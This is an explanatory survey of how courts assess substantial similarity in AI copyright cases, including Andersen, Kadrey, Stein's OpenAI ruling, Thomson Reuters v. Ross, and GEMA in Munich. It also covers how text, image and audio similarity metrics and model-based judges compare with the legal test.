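The first plaintiffs tried to avoid comparing works. In Andersen v. Stability AI, filed in January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists argued that every image generated by Stable Diffusion was an infringing derivative work (a work based on an earlier one, such as a film based on a novel) because the model had trained on their art. Their complaint conceded that an output was unlikely to match any particular training image closely. In October 2023 William Orrick, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, dismissed most of the claims and doubted that the theory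 could survive without something like an allegation of substantial similarity.

Judge Vince Chhabria took the same view a month later in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by authors over the Llama models. The authors had not identified any output that reproduced or adapted part of their books, and he rejected their argument that they did not need to. In February 2024 a third California judge dismissed a similar claim against OpenAI for the same reason.

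Whitford (2026) reports in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* that judges were still requiring substantial similarity in the spring of 2026. Whitford calls the trend welcome for defendants, partly because infringing outputs may undermine the industry's argument that training is fair use. The rulings described here support the finding that judges still require similarity, though plaintiffs who can show a few detailed outputs have met the requirement without much trouble. The requirement applies only to claims about outputs. A developer that downloads a whole book for training has made a complete copy, so there is little to compare.

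The artists in Andersen rewrote their complaint, and in August 2024 Orrick let them continue on a different theory, that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their pictures. They had quoted Stability's chief executive as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them. They also showed pictures generated from prompts that included artists' names, but Orrick did not decide whether any of those was substantially similar to a plaintiff's work. The copyright claims continue against Stability, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the new hearing date as September 29, 2027, with no trial date set.

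### Outputs in the rulings on training

In June 2025 two judges of the same San Francisco court ruled on whether training language models on books was fair use. Neither had to compare an output with a book. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the authors did not allege that the company's model, Claude, had given users infringing text, and Judge William Alsup wrote that they would have had a different case if Claude had done so. According to Bruni's *Training on Trial*, Alsup also relied on the absence of that allegation when he rejected the argument that Claude's outputs would harm the market for the authors' books. The case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated copies, which received final approval in July 2026 (Law360, *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). The settlement did not release claims about outputs.

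In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria had evidence from experts who had tried to make Llama reproduce the plaintiffs' books. Even with prompts designed for the purpose, it would not produce more than about 50 words from any of them. Later measurements also found that Llama had barely memorized Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but these results are weak evidence about other authors' books, since the same family of models had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter*. Chhabria ruled for Meta on training. Although these plaintiffs had not proved it, he also thought that outputs could harm authors by flooding the market even if they resembled no particular book, in which case a low similarity score would not rule out harm.

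### Summaries of novels

The most important American ruling on similarity in AI outputs came in October 2025, when Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan refused to dismiss a claim by authors that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their novels. Stein is handling the combined suits of authors and news publishers against OpenAI. The authors had not attached any outputs to their complaint. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that Stein considered the ones they submitted later because the complaint relied on them. He also found that the authors had adequately alleged copying in fact by claiming that OpenAI had access to the books and that the outputs were based on them.

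Stein focused on two examples, a detailed summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. He compared them with the novel's setting, plot and characters under the Second Circuit's "more discerning observer" test, which ignores unprotected material. He concluded that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar because it conveyed the novel's tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original" (quoted in Publishers Weekly, *Authors' Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward*). IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) notes that he would have reached the same result under the ordinary observer test.

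Stein did not find that even the *Game of Thrones* summary infringed, and he did not consider fair use. He said that most of the other outputs were much less detailed and that he did not need to address them, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025).

Stein's reasoning has a precedent in a 1993 Second Circuit decision, which found that a book recounting episodes of the television series *Twin Peaks* in detail had infringed. But the same reasoning could also cover a long plot summary on Wikipedia, whose authors would then need a fair use defence. A short enough summary states only the general idea of the story, and Stein did not have to decide how short it must be.

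A program that looks for shared five-word sequences would score a summary written in new sentences close to zero, but Stein thought a jury could find such a summary infringing.

Both sides have since asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training was fair use, the main issue. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6 (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). The parties finished their own briefs later that month, and Stein will now schedule a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

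### Summaries of news

Two weeks after Stein's ruling, Judge Colleen McMahon of the same court considered news summaries in Advance Local Media v. Cohere. A group of publishers alleged that Cohere's system produced verbatim copies of their articles, close paraphrases, and summaries that readers could use in place of the originals. Cohere asked her to dismiss the claim over the summaries, arguing that they shared only facts with the articles. She refused, but did not find that any summary infringed. In a commentary, the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup says it was enough at that stage for the publishers to allege that the system closely tracked the articles' phrasing, structure and style.

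Different features mattered in the two cases because Martin invented his plot, whereas a newspaper doesn't own the events it reports. Retelling everything that happened may therefore take protected expression from the novel but none from the article. A program that compared sequences of events would score both summaries the same way unless someone specified that one source was a novel and the other was a news report.

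According to ECJ, McMahon also declined to treat the percentage of text copied as decisive, because a short passage can be the heart of a work. The Second Circuit had similarly written in its 1999 case about a Japanese newspaper that a word count alone could not determine infringement.

### Song lyrics and film characters

Music publishers have taken a claim about outputs further than the authors have. In Concord v. Anthropic, they asked Judge Eumi Lee in March 2026 to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training on them and in Claude's outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic filed its own motion in April, arguing that training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*,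 2026).

At an October 21 hearing, Judge Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At an October 30 hearing, she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output the case involved. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* quotes her calling Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery". She had not ruled when that hearing ended. In a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, a California judge dismissed the publishers' claims on November 4 but let them try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

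The categories matter because courts can treat them differently even when their scores are similar. Suppose an output has 20 lines, four copied from each of five songs. A search for copied text would score the output at 100%, but only 20% of it matches any one song. A court would compare it with each song in turn, ask how important the four lines are to that song, and then consider whether combining them was fair use. If all 20 lines came from one song, the score would still be 100%, but the copyright owner would have a much stronger claim.

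Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over their characters in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The complaints set generated pictures beside images of characters such as Darth Vader, Shrek and Batman. Warner Bros. alleged that a prompt for a "classic comic book superhero battle", which names no characters, produced pictures of the studio's heroes. If so, this suggests that the likeness came from the model, because the user didn't describe the characters.

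The studios can rely on the Batmobile decision, so a low similarity score against any single film frame would not rule out infringement by a generated picture. Judges in these cases have mostly dealt with other matters. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that in August 2026 the studios were resisting Midjourney's attempt to narrow the suit, relying on a Supreme Court ruling about liability for other people's infringement. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on September 29 a magistrate judge approved a plan requiring Midjourney to copy all the pictures and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. That evidence will help the studios prove access, but similarity remains to be decided.

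### A judge who compared thousands of short texts

Thomson Reuters v. Ross did not involve generative AI, but it is the best example of one judge comparing texts on a large scale. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross was a start-up building a competing search engine, which answered questions with passages from court opinions and generated no text of its own. To train it, Ross bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor, whose lawyers had used headnotes to write the memos' questions. Thomson Reuters said that those questions copied its headnotes.

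Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge hearing the case in a trial court, largely left these issues for a jury in 2023. He later reopened them, and MLex's *Flattened fair use factors fall flat with US judge* (2024) reports that he told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether he or the jury should decide substantial similarity. In February 2025, he ruled in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the issue often belongs to a jury, but a judge can decide it where no reasonable jury could disagree.

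Bibas then compared each headnote with the memo question and with the court opinion that the headnote summarised. Everyone agreed that the contractor had access to Westlaw, and if the question looked more like the headnote than like the opinion, that was strong evidence that its writer had copied the headnote. Ross's own expert had already reported that the questions in one batch closely resembled the headnotes. Bibas treated this as conceding the point, but he still read the batch himself.

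To assess substantial similarity, the judge asked whether an ordinary user of headnotes would find the question similar to the headnote, and noted that, as a lawyer and judge, he was one himself. He rejected Ross's argument that a question had to be virtually identical to infringe, though he agreed that a text with less protected expression requires a closer match.

| Headnotes | What Bibas decided in 2025 |
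|---|---|
| All 21,787 that Thomson Reuters said Ross had infringed | Refused to rule for Ross on any of them |
| A batch of 5,367 | Left for trial, because Thomson Reuters had argued only that Ross left them off its list of headnotes that quote opinions word for word or nearly so |
| A batch of 2,830 | Compared one by one |
| 2,243 from that batch | Ruled that Ross had copied them and that the questions were substantially similar |
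| The rest of that batch | Left for trial |

A program could imitate much of this by scoring each question against the headnote and the opinion, then picking out those that match only the headnote closely. A question that scored 0.8 against the headnote and 0.1 against the opinion would probably be among Bibas's clear cases. But some headnotes quote the opinion word for word, and a question copied from one of them would score 1.0 against both. Bibas held that even these headnotes were original, because an editor had chosen which words to take, but he would not rule on them without a trial. Even the highest possible similarity score could not settle whether such a question was copied from the headnote, since it might have come straight from the opinion.

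The comparison was also unusually easy to set up, because the unprotected material for every headnote was in one known document. For a novel or a drawing, no single document contains everything the author did not invent. Bibas also ruled only on the headnotes he was confident about, and a reliable measure would have been most useful for the ones he left for trial.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and two neighbouring states, affirmed Bibas's ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). It held that the headnotes were original and that Ross's use of them was not fair, the only two questions before it. Ross did not contest on appeal that the contractor had copied headnotes, and the judges described Bibas's comparisons in a footnote without reviewing them. The decision therefore does not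 establish that a judge may generally decide similarity as he did.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got merger wrong. The record gives this objection some support, because Westlaw's guidelines told editors to generally follow the court's own language, and there are only so many ways to state a legal rule briefly and accurately. Bibas had answered that there are many ways to express a point of law. This disagreement affects the result for thousands of texts, and counting shared words would not settle it.

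### Judges without juries in Europe

Professional judges decide copyright cases throughout the European Union, and almost always in England. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim by GEMA, the German music-rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and "Bochum". ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, sometimes with errors. The judges compared the outputs with the originals, found the lyrics recognisable, and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They held that both the memorised lyrics inside the model and the outputs infringed. They also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rejecting its argument that users were responsible. Anthropic is now making a similar argument in California. OpenAI appealed the Munich ruling.

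The judges in Munich had an easy comparison because most of the words were the same. An English judge might have faced a harder one in Getty Images v. Stability AI, but during the 2025 trial Getty dropped its claim that some of Stable Diffusion's outputs reproduced its photographs. Stability had by then blocked the prompts that produced those outputs. On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim because the model did not store copies of the photographs. Her conclusion conflicts with the Munich court's on whether a model can itself be a copy, although the two courts applied different laws to different models. Smith found a few trademark infringements where outputs carried versions of Getty's watermarks. She later allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright point.

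The Court of Justice of the European Union set out a test for copying in December 2025, in the joined cases Mio and konektra, which were about dining tables and modular furniture. The court held that national judges must ask whether the accused product recognisably reproduces creative elements of the protected work. A shared overall impression is not the test, because that standard belongs to the separate law of registered designs. A work's degree of originality also doesn't affect how much protection it receives.

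The EU approach is very different from the Ninth Circuit's intrinsic test, which asks jurors only for an overall impression. It is more like the extrinsic test, except that American courts require a closer match when a work's protection is thin, while the EU approach applies the same test to every work that qualifies for protection. That difference would matter to anyone setting a similarity threshold.

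### Does a professional judge make similarity easier to measure?

A program trained on rulings with written reasons would have better material than one trained on unexplained verdicts. The Munich judges, for example, explained why coincidence was impossible, and Bibas described the pattern he was looking for.

Judges do not necessarily agree more often than jurors do. In Designers Guild v Russell Williams, an English case about two striped floral fabrics, the trial judge found infringement. The Court of Appeal made its own comparison and reversed him, but the House of Lords restored his decision in 2000. The Lords thought that whether a copied part is substantial depends more on its quality than its quantity, and that appeal judges should be slow to replace a trial judge's view with their own. In Thomson Reuters v Ross, Judge Bibas changed his own view. In 2023 he thought that the originality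 of the headnotes depended on how much they overlapped with the judicial opinions and was a question for a jury, but in 2025 he ruled that all of them were original.

The EU test is easier to break into parts than "total concept and feel", and software could help with one part. Once a judge had decided which elements of a table were creative, a program might find where they recur in another design. The judge would still have to decide how much alteration would make them unrecognisable. The Court of Justice gave no number for either decision, and national courts could apply the test differently.

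### Automated scores as evidence

No court appears to have accepted or rejected an automated similarity score as proof that an AI output is substantially similar to a source work. Judge McMahon's refusal to rely on percentages in Cohere comes closest to a rejection, but she was deciding what publishers must allege, and no program's score was in evidence. In Ross, Judge Bibas used an expert's report on copying in fact, then judged substantial similarity by reading the texts himself.

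Courts have considered measurements in these cases mainly on questions other than substantial similarity. In Kadrey, the 50-word limit was evidence of what Llama could reproduce and formed part of a fair use ruling. In October 2026 OpenAI told Stein that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI added that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates. The motion it was opposing covered only training, and Stein has not ruled on that motion.

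That rate, 1.2 in a million conversations, supports OpenAI's claim that verbatim copying is rare. It doesn't help decide whether any one of the 24 infringed, since some may have been quotations that anyone could use. A search for verbatim text would also miss the kind of output that Stein had already considered, a summary of *A Game of Thrones* written in new words.

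## Scoring similarity by text, image and audio measures

A program that scores similarity has to compare something specific, such as strings of words, pixels, notes, or numbers that a neural network computes from each work. The choice can reverse the result. A count of shared phrases would miss the *Game of Thrones* summary, but a measure of shared meaning would probably give it a high score.

### Text measures

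The simplest text measures count shared sequences of words. For the Jaccard overlap, a program lists every sequence of three consecutive words in each text, then divides the number of sequences that are on both lists by the number that are on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two lists, and the score runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical lists). Because the denominator counts both texts, a long text lowers the score. Suppose a 100,000-word novel contains 300 consecutive words from a 1,000-word story and nothing else matches. The score is about 0.003, although the novelist took 30% of the story.

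ROUGE-N, one of a family of measures that researchers designed for grading summaries, divides by the source work's sequences alone:

ROUGE-N = Σ min(C_gen(g), C_ref(g)) / Σ C_ref(g)

Here C_gen(g) and C_ref(g) are the numbers of times the sequence g occurs in the generated text and in the source work, and N is the length of the sequences. With three-word sequences, the copied story would score about 0.30.

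Other measures depend on word order across the whole text:

- **Longest common run.** This is the greatest number of consecutive words that appear in both texts. Changing one word in the middle of a copied passage cuts it roughly in half.
- **ROUGE-L.** The program finds the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual score is 2L / (m + n).
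- **Edit distance.** This is the smallest number d of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It becomes a similarity score as 1 − d / max(m, n).

Researchers often report several similarity measures at once. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce copying while a model generates text, uses six measures of overlap. One adds up all the copied runs of at least six words. The paper's word-based measures cover only the first 100 words, so they would miss copying that began later.

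Embeddings are meant to capture meaning instead of wording. A neural network converts each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) uses embedding similarity as a sign that a model has reworded a text while keeping its meaning. But a text's meaning includes its ideas and facts, which copyright does not protect.

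### A worked example

Suppose a story contains this sentence:

> It was a dark and stormy night when Mara, the lighthouse keeper, put out the lamp to wreck her brother's ship.

Someone paraphrases it, keeping both characters and the betrayal:

> During a gale, Mara let the lighthouse go dark so that her brother's boat would hit the rocks.

Someone else writes about a different subject but begins with the same stock phrase, which the novelist Edward Bulwer-Lytton published in 1830:

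> It was a dark and stormy night, and the bakery had run out of bread.

If capitals and punctuation are ignored, the story's sentence has 21 words, which form 19 three-word sequences. The paraphrase has 16 sequences, and none of them appear in the story's sentence. The bakery sentence has 13, of which five do: "it was a", "was a dark", "a dark and", "dark and stormy" and "and stormy night". Its Jaccard overlap with the story's sentence is 5 / (19 + 13 − 5), or 0.19.

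| Compared with the story's sentence | Paraphrase | Bakery sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap, three-word sequences | 0 | 0.19 |
| Longest common run | 2 words | 7 words |
| ROUGE-L | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Word edits needed (fewer means more alike) | 19 | 12 |

The bakery sentence scores as more similar than the paraphrase on all four measures. *Anchored Decoding* counts a ROUGE-L score above 0.4 as a sign of copying, a threshold that would flag the bakery sentence and miss the paraphrase.

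A program with a list of stock phrases could delete the shared opening, which would reduce the bakery sentence's Jaccard overlap to zero and fix the false alarm. The paraphrase would still score zero. An embedding would probably rank the paraphrase higher, as it should, but it might also give a high score to an independent story about another lighthouse keeper who wrecks a ship.

Copyright probably does not protect one sentence's worth of plot, but a scene-by-scene paraphrase of the whole story could infringe, even though it would score just as low on measures that count shared words.

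### Image measures

The most basic image measure compares two pictures pixel by pixel and averages the squared differences in brightness:

D = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Each picture has n pixels, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the first and second picture. Small shifts can change the distance a lot. If a picture has vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The distance between the original and the shifted picture is then as large as possible, although the two look the same.

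Copy-detection networks are designed to recognise altered copies of a picture. One of them, SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), was trained to give a picture and its altered versions, such as cropped or recoloured ones, similar embeddings, and to give different pictures different ones. A program then compares two pictures by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. SSCD would be good at finding a cropped or recoloured copy of the illustrator's fox, but its training did not teach it to match the same fox redrawn in a new pose.

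CLIP, a widely used network from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with their captions. Two artists who independently drew a fox in a raincoat could get a high CLIP similarity score because the same caption fits both drawings. DreamSim adjusts embeddings like CLIP's to match people's judgments about which of two pictures looks more like a third. This brings its scores closer to an audience's response, but those people were judging overall likeness and had no reason to ignore features that copyright doesn't protect.

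Researchers choose thresholds to suit what they are looking for. Haviv and colleagues note that studies searching for memorized photographs use embeddings with high similarity thresholds, so that only pictures people can't tell apart count as matches. This is reasonable for works with thin protection, but it would miss most infringing drawings of a character.

### Audio measures

An audio fingerprint identifies a particular recording. The program finds the strongest frequencies at each moment and stores them in pairs, recording the two frequencies and the time between them. To compare two recordings, it looks for pairs that occur in both and checks whether they line up:

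score = the largest number of matching pairs with the same value of t_A − t_B

Here t_A and t_B are the times at which a pair occurs in each recording. If a clip starts 40 seconds into a song, t_A and t_B will differ by 40 seconds for most true matches, while the differences for accidental matches will be scattered. This works even in a noisy room. But if another singer performs the song in a different key, the frequencies change and fingerprinting produces few or no matches, even though the composition is the same.

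Melody matching is more useful for compositions. A program can represent a tune by the steps between its notes, so the key doesn't matter. "Frère Jacques" begins C, D, E, C, which is up two semitones, up two, then down four. Starting on G gives G, A, B, G, with the same steps. The program can then compare lists of steps by their longest common run or edit distance, as it would compare words.

*MelodySim* (2025) trains a network on pieces of music that were altered in many ways but kept their main melody. It argues that shared chord progressions and drum patterns should not count, because so much popular music uses the same ones. It also cites a study of 17 plagiarism lawsuits in which melody took priority, but always in combination with another feature, usually rhythm. Focusing on melody fits these cases fairly well. But a shared melody may itself be commonplace, and the verdict against Michael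 Bolton rested on a combination of ordinary elements.

*MelodySim* acknowledges that there is no fixed set of rules for what counts as plagiarism in music.

### Experiments on reworded copying

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tests language models for near-exact copying and for copying of plots and characters. To test for near-exact copying, it gives a model 200 words from one of 16 novels and asks for a continuation. It counts the continuation as a copy if its ROUGE-L score against the novel's next 50 words is above 0.8.

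For plots and characters, the researchers used 118 novels with published study guides. GPT-4 extracted about twenty important events from each guide's summary. They then gave the model an opening based on one event and asked it to write an original story. A second model checked which of the novel's events appeared in that story, and a program searched it for the characters' names. The researchers set thresholds of five events and three characters.

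| Share of outputs over the threshold | Near-exact text | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with exact copying blocked | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The blocking method rejects any word that would complete a sequence from the protected text. It removed almost all the near-exact copying by Llama 3 70B but barely changed its copying of events and characters. Filters that look for exact matches miss reworded copies. GPT-4 also did less near-exact copying than GPT-3.5 but shared more events and characters with the originals. Learned Hand wrote in *Nichols* that protection cannot be limited to the literal text, or "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

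The columns use different tasks and thresholds, so the table does not show that models copy characters more often than text. The non-literal measures are also rough. Human annotators agreed with only 68% of the events that the event detector reported. The character measure depends on names, which copyright does not protect on their own. It would miss a copied character with a new name, and could count an unrelated story that used the same first names.

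Later studies have had the same difficulty with paraphrase. *ISACL* (2025) tries to predict from a model's internal activity whether it is about to reproduce protected text, and its predictions were less accurate for paraphrased copying than for literal copying. The researchers sorted even the paraphrased training examples by ROUGE score, using the top and bottom 30%, so a measure of shared wording helped to decide what counted as a paraphrased copy.

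Measures of shared words work well when the copying is literal. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) found that exact-match and ROUGE scores rose from almost zero to nearly one when researchers trained a model further on particular books. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) found that the few differences between the real *Harry Potter* and the version Llama 3.1 70B generated were mostly formatting changes or American spellings in place of British ones. For a text that close to the original, an expert's choice among these measures hardly matters.

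### Experiments on characters

Characters are harder to score because the same one can appear in any pose or setting. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4V, a model that can analyse images, to judge whether generated pictures of 50 popular characters were recognisable as the intended character, rather than comparing pictures directly. These judgements were 82.5% accurate.

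An open image model produced about 60% of the characters tested when the prompt named them, and about 48% when the prompt described them in around 60 words without naming them. The two-word prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario.

In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues, mostly at Sony AI, ran a much larger test for *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. They gave 14 image generators 1,809 prompts covering 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. For most generators, 30–45% of the prompts produced a recognisable result. Prompts that described the subject without naming it did so 27–28% of the time on average.

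These rates depend on an automatic detector that was not very accurate. The researchers tested 14 vision-language models (models that read both images and text) on 14,809 human-labelled images. The best model had an F1 score of 71.3%, a measure that combines the share of its detections that were right with the share of real cases it found. About 46% of the images contained the character, celebrity or logo, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 63%. The detector tended to over-report protected material, so the true rates may be lower.

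Some of the detector's errors may also come from the test's design. The labels recorded whether an image contained one particular character, celebrity or logo, while the detector had to decide whether it contained any. If an image labeled as not containing Batman included a Nike logo, the detector could be marked wrong for flagging the image.

A high rate would not prove infringement. A celebrity's face and a company's logo mainly raise questions under laws other than copyright, and Hoag and colleagues say that their judgment of recognisability differs from the legal test.

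Researchers can also assume an answer when they label their test data. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) uses 250 videos as examples of leakage, all made by giving a generator reference images of 50 "copyrighted concepts". Its 250 clean examples came from text prompts about 50 other concepts, with no reference image. The labels therefore record whether the generator received a reference image. But He and colleagues had shown that a text prompt alone can produce a protected character, so the clean set may contain some infringing videos. Some of the "leaking" videos may also differ so much from the reference images that they contain no protected expression.

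Asking a model whether it recognises a character has become common. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) does this alongside CLIP similarity and LPIPS, which measures how differently an image network responds to two pictures. The recognition test works for Mickey Mouse, but a model probably won't recognise the illustrator's fox unless someone shows it her drawing.

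### Where the score and the law disagree

Some high scores come from material that nobody owns. By one of Cooper and colleagues' measures, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 48.80% of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 39.39% of *A Game of Thrones*. Lewis Carroll's novel came out in 1865, so anyone can copy all of it. A list of publication dates would identify such books, but it wouldn't settle the status of a generic mannequin that online shops use to display T-shirts. Haviv and colleagues think the mannequin has arguably become too standard to protect.

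A high score can also result from independent creation, as in Lemley's example of the two penguin pictures. This happens in music too. When the composer Leslie Baxter sued John Williams, claiming that the theme from *E.T.* copied his song "Joy", the Ninth Circuit (1987) noted that evidence of the same sequence of notes in other works could rebut an inference of copying by showing that coincidence was likely.

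Some copying takes a protected character or plot but scores low because the words or pixels are different, as with Mario in a new pose or a detailed retelling of a novel. Embeddings and character detectors may catch some of these cases, but they are more likely to flag works that share only an idea or a genre. A threshold low enough to catch every retelling will probably also flag many independent stories.

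Two works can also get a low similarity score even if they share a short but distinctive part. In Baxter's case, the judges said a jury could find substantial similarity from a small portion if it was "qualitatively important". They cited a 1924 ruling by Learned Hand that a repeated eight-note figure infringed a song's copyright. A program that averages over a whole song would give little weight to eight notes, and one that reports the longest run would find them but could not measure their importance.

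Short matches do not always infringe. In *Newton v. Diamond* (2003), the Beastie Boys had sampled six seconds, containing three notes, of a performance by the flautist James Newton. The Ninth Circuit assumed that those notes were original enough to protect, but held that the copying was *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to be unlawful. It reached the same result in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), about a 0.23-second burst of horns in Madonna's "Vogue". A fingerprint might well correctly identify samples like these as copied, but the copying still would not infringe.

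### Why the law supplies no threshold

In Baxter's lawsuit, the Ninth Circuit rejected the kind of rule under which copying five or more notes infringes, although such a rule would fit those sampling cases and Hand's 1924 ruling. The trial judge had ended the case because he heard no substantial similarity, describing his ear as "as lay as they come". On appeal, Williams and the other defendants argued that the only similarity was a sequence of six notes, which copyright did not protect. The judges answered that "no bright line rule exists as to what quantum of similarity is permitted". They also cited the treatise *Nimmer on Copyright* for the point that there is no basis for believing that copying three bars of music can never infringe.

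The judges thought reasonable people could disagree about whether the songs were substantially similar, so they sent the case back for trial, and Williams eventually won. Neither his victory in a case about six notes nor Hand's ruling on eight notes sets a threshold for infringement that applies to every song.

Other courts have declined to rely on quantities, as the Second Circuit did in the Japanese newspaper case. This is sensible because a percentage depends on which work is the denominator, as the 1,000-word story inside the long novel illustrates. A single number would also leave out how thick the source work's protection is and how important the copied part is to that work.

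The thresholds in research papers do not settle infringement. *CopyBench* sets its ROUGE-L threshold at 0.8, while *Anchored Decoding* sets its at 0.4. The bakery sentence, which scores 0.50, would exceed only the second. Chen and colleagues warn readers not to draw legal conclusions from their experiments, and He and colleagues call a universal quantitative definition of infringement "legally infeasible".

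*Striking Similarities* (2019) examines whether a number calculated from the music in past lawsuits could separate infringing songs from non-infringing ones. With enough cases, a researcher could probably find the cut-off that fits them best, but it would only predict later outcomes and would not bind a jury.

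## Programs that try to apply the legal test

A count of shared words leaves out most of what a court considers. Some researchers have therefore built programs that follow a court's steps, working out what copyright protects before comparing the works. The most direct way is to give an AI model the two works and some legal instructions, and ask for a judgment.

### A panel of models for pictures

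Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, adapted the abstraction, filtration and comparison procedure from software cases to pictures. They used several copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads both images and text:

1. One copy describes both pictures in words, including their composition, theme, colours and textures.
2. A second copy lists the elements that copyright probably doesn't protect, such as common patterns, and names what is left.
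3. Three more copies study the pictures and the lists, along with example pairs that people had scored. Each gives a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence level and a reason. They then read each other's answers and can revise their own, for up to five rounds.
4. A final copy combines the answers into one score, and the program reports infringement if the score is above a threshold.

Unlike a pixel comparison, GPT-4o uses some outside knowledge in the second step. That may include the fact that animals in picture books often wear yellow raincoats. But its answer is still a guess based on general knowledge, and two image files don't show whether a photographer arranged a pose or merely recorded it.

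Liu and colleagues tested CopyJudge on 4,000 pairs of pictures that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted a rating of 4 or 5 as infringement. They also generated pictures of ten famous cartoon characters and ten artworks, and chose 60 that they considered infringing and 60 that they did not. The table compares CopyJudge's accuracy with that of two programs that compare embeddings.

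| Method | Pairs rated by people | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyJudge | 75.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| PDF-Emb, trained on 36,000 rated pairs | 79.9% | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| SSCD, the copy-detection network | 43.7% | 58.3% | 90.0% |

CopyJudge's 75.7% is less impressive than it looks. The published scores imply that only about 27% of the rated pairs counted as infringing, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 73% of the time. They also imply that CopyJudge missed about half of the infringing pairs. (SSCD did so badly partly because the researchers set each threshold to maximise the F1 score, not accuracy.)

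The ratings are also a poor test of the legal steps because they measured how alike the pictures were, including features no one could own. A program that correctly ignored a stock sunset could therefore score lower. In a smaller test on 200 pairs, GPT-4o scored 73.7% without the legal steps and 76.5% with abstraction and filtration. Showing it the human-scored examples instead of the legal steps also gave 76.5%. Repeated runs varied by a point or two, so the benefit of filtering is small and uncertain.

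Other tests suggest that models flag too many pictures as infringing. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven models on pictures of Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Super Mario, mixed with near misses made by telling a generator to avoid the character. Claude 3.5 caught every infringing Spider-Man picture, but 58% of the Spider-Man pictures it flagged were near misses. Giving it labelled examples first reduced that to 44%. Newer models probably do better, although Hoag and colleagues found the same tendency in 2026. People labelled the pictures by judging whether each one resembled the character, which is easier than judging infringement.

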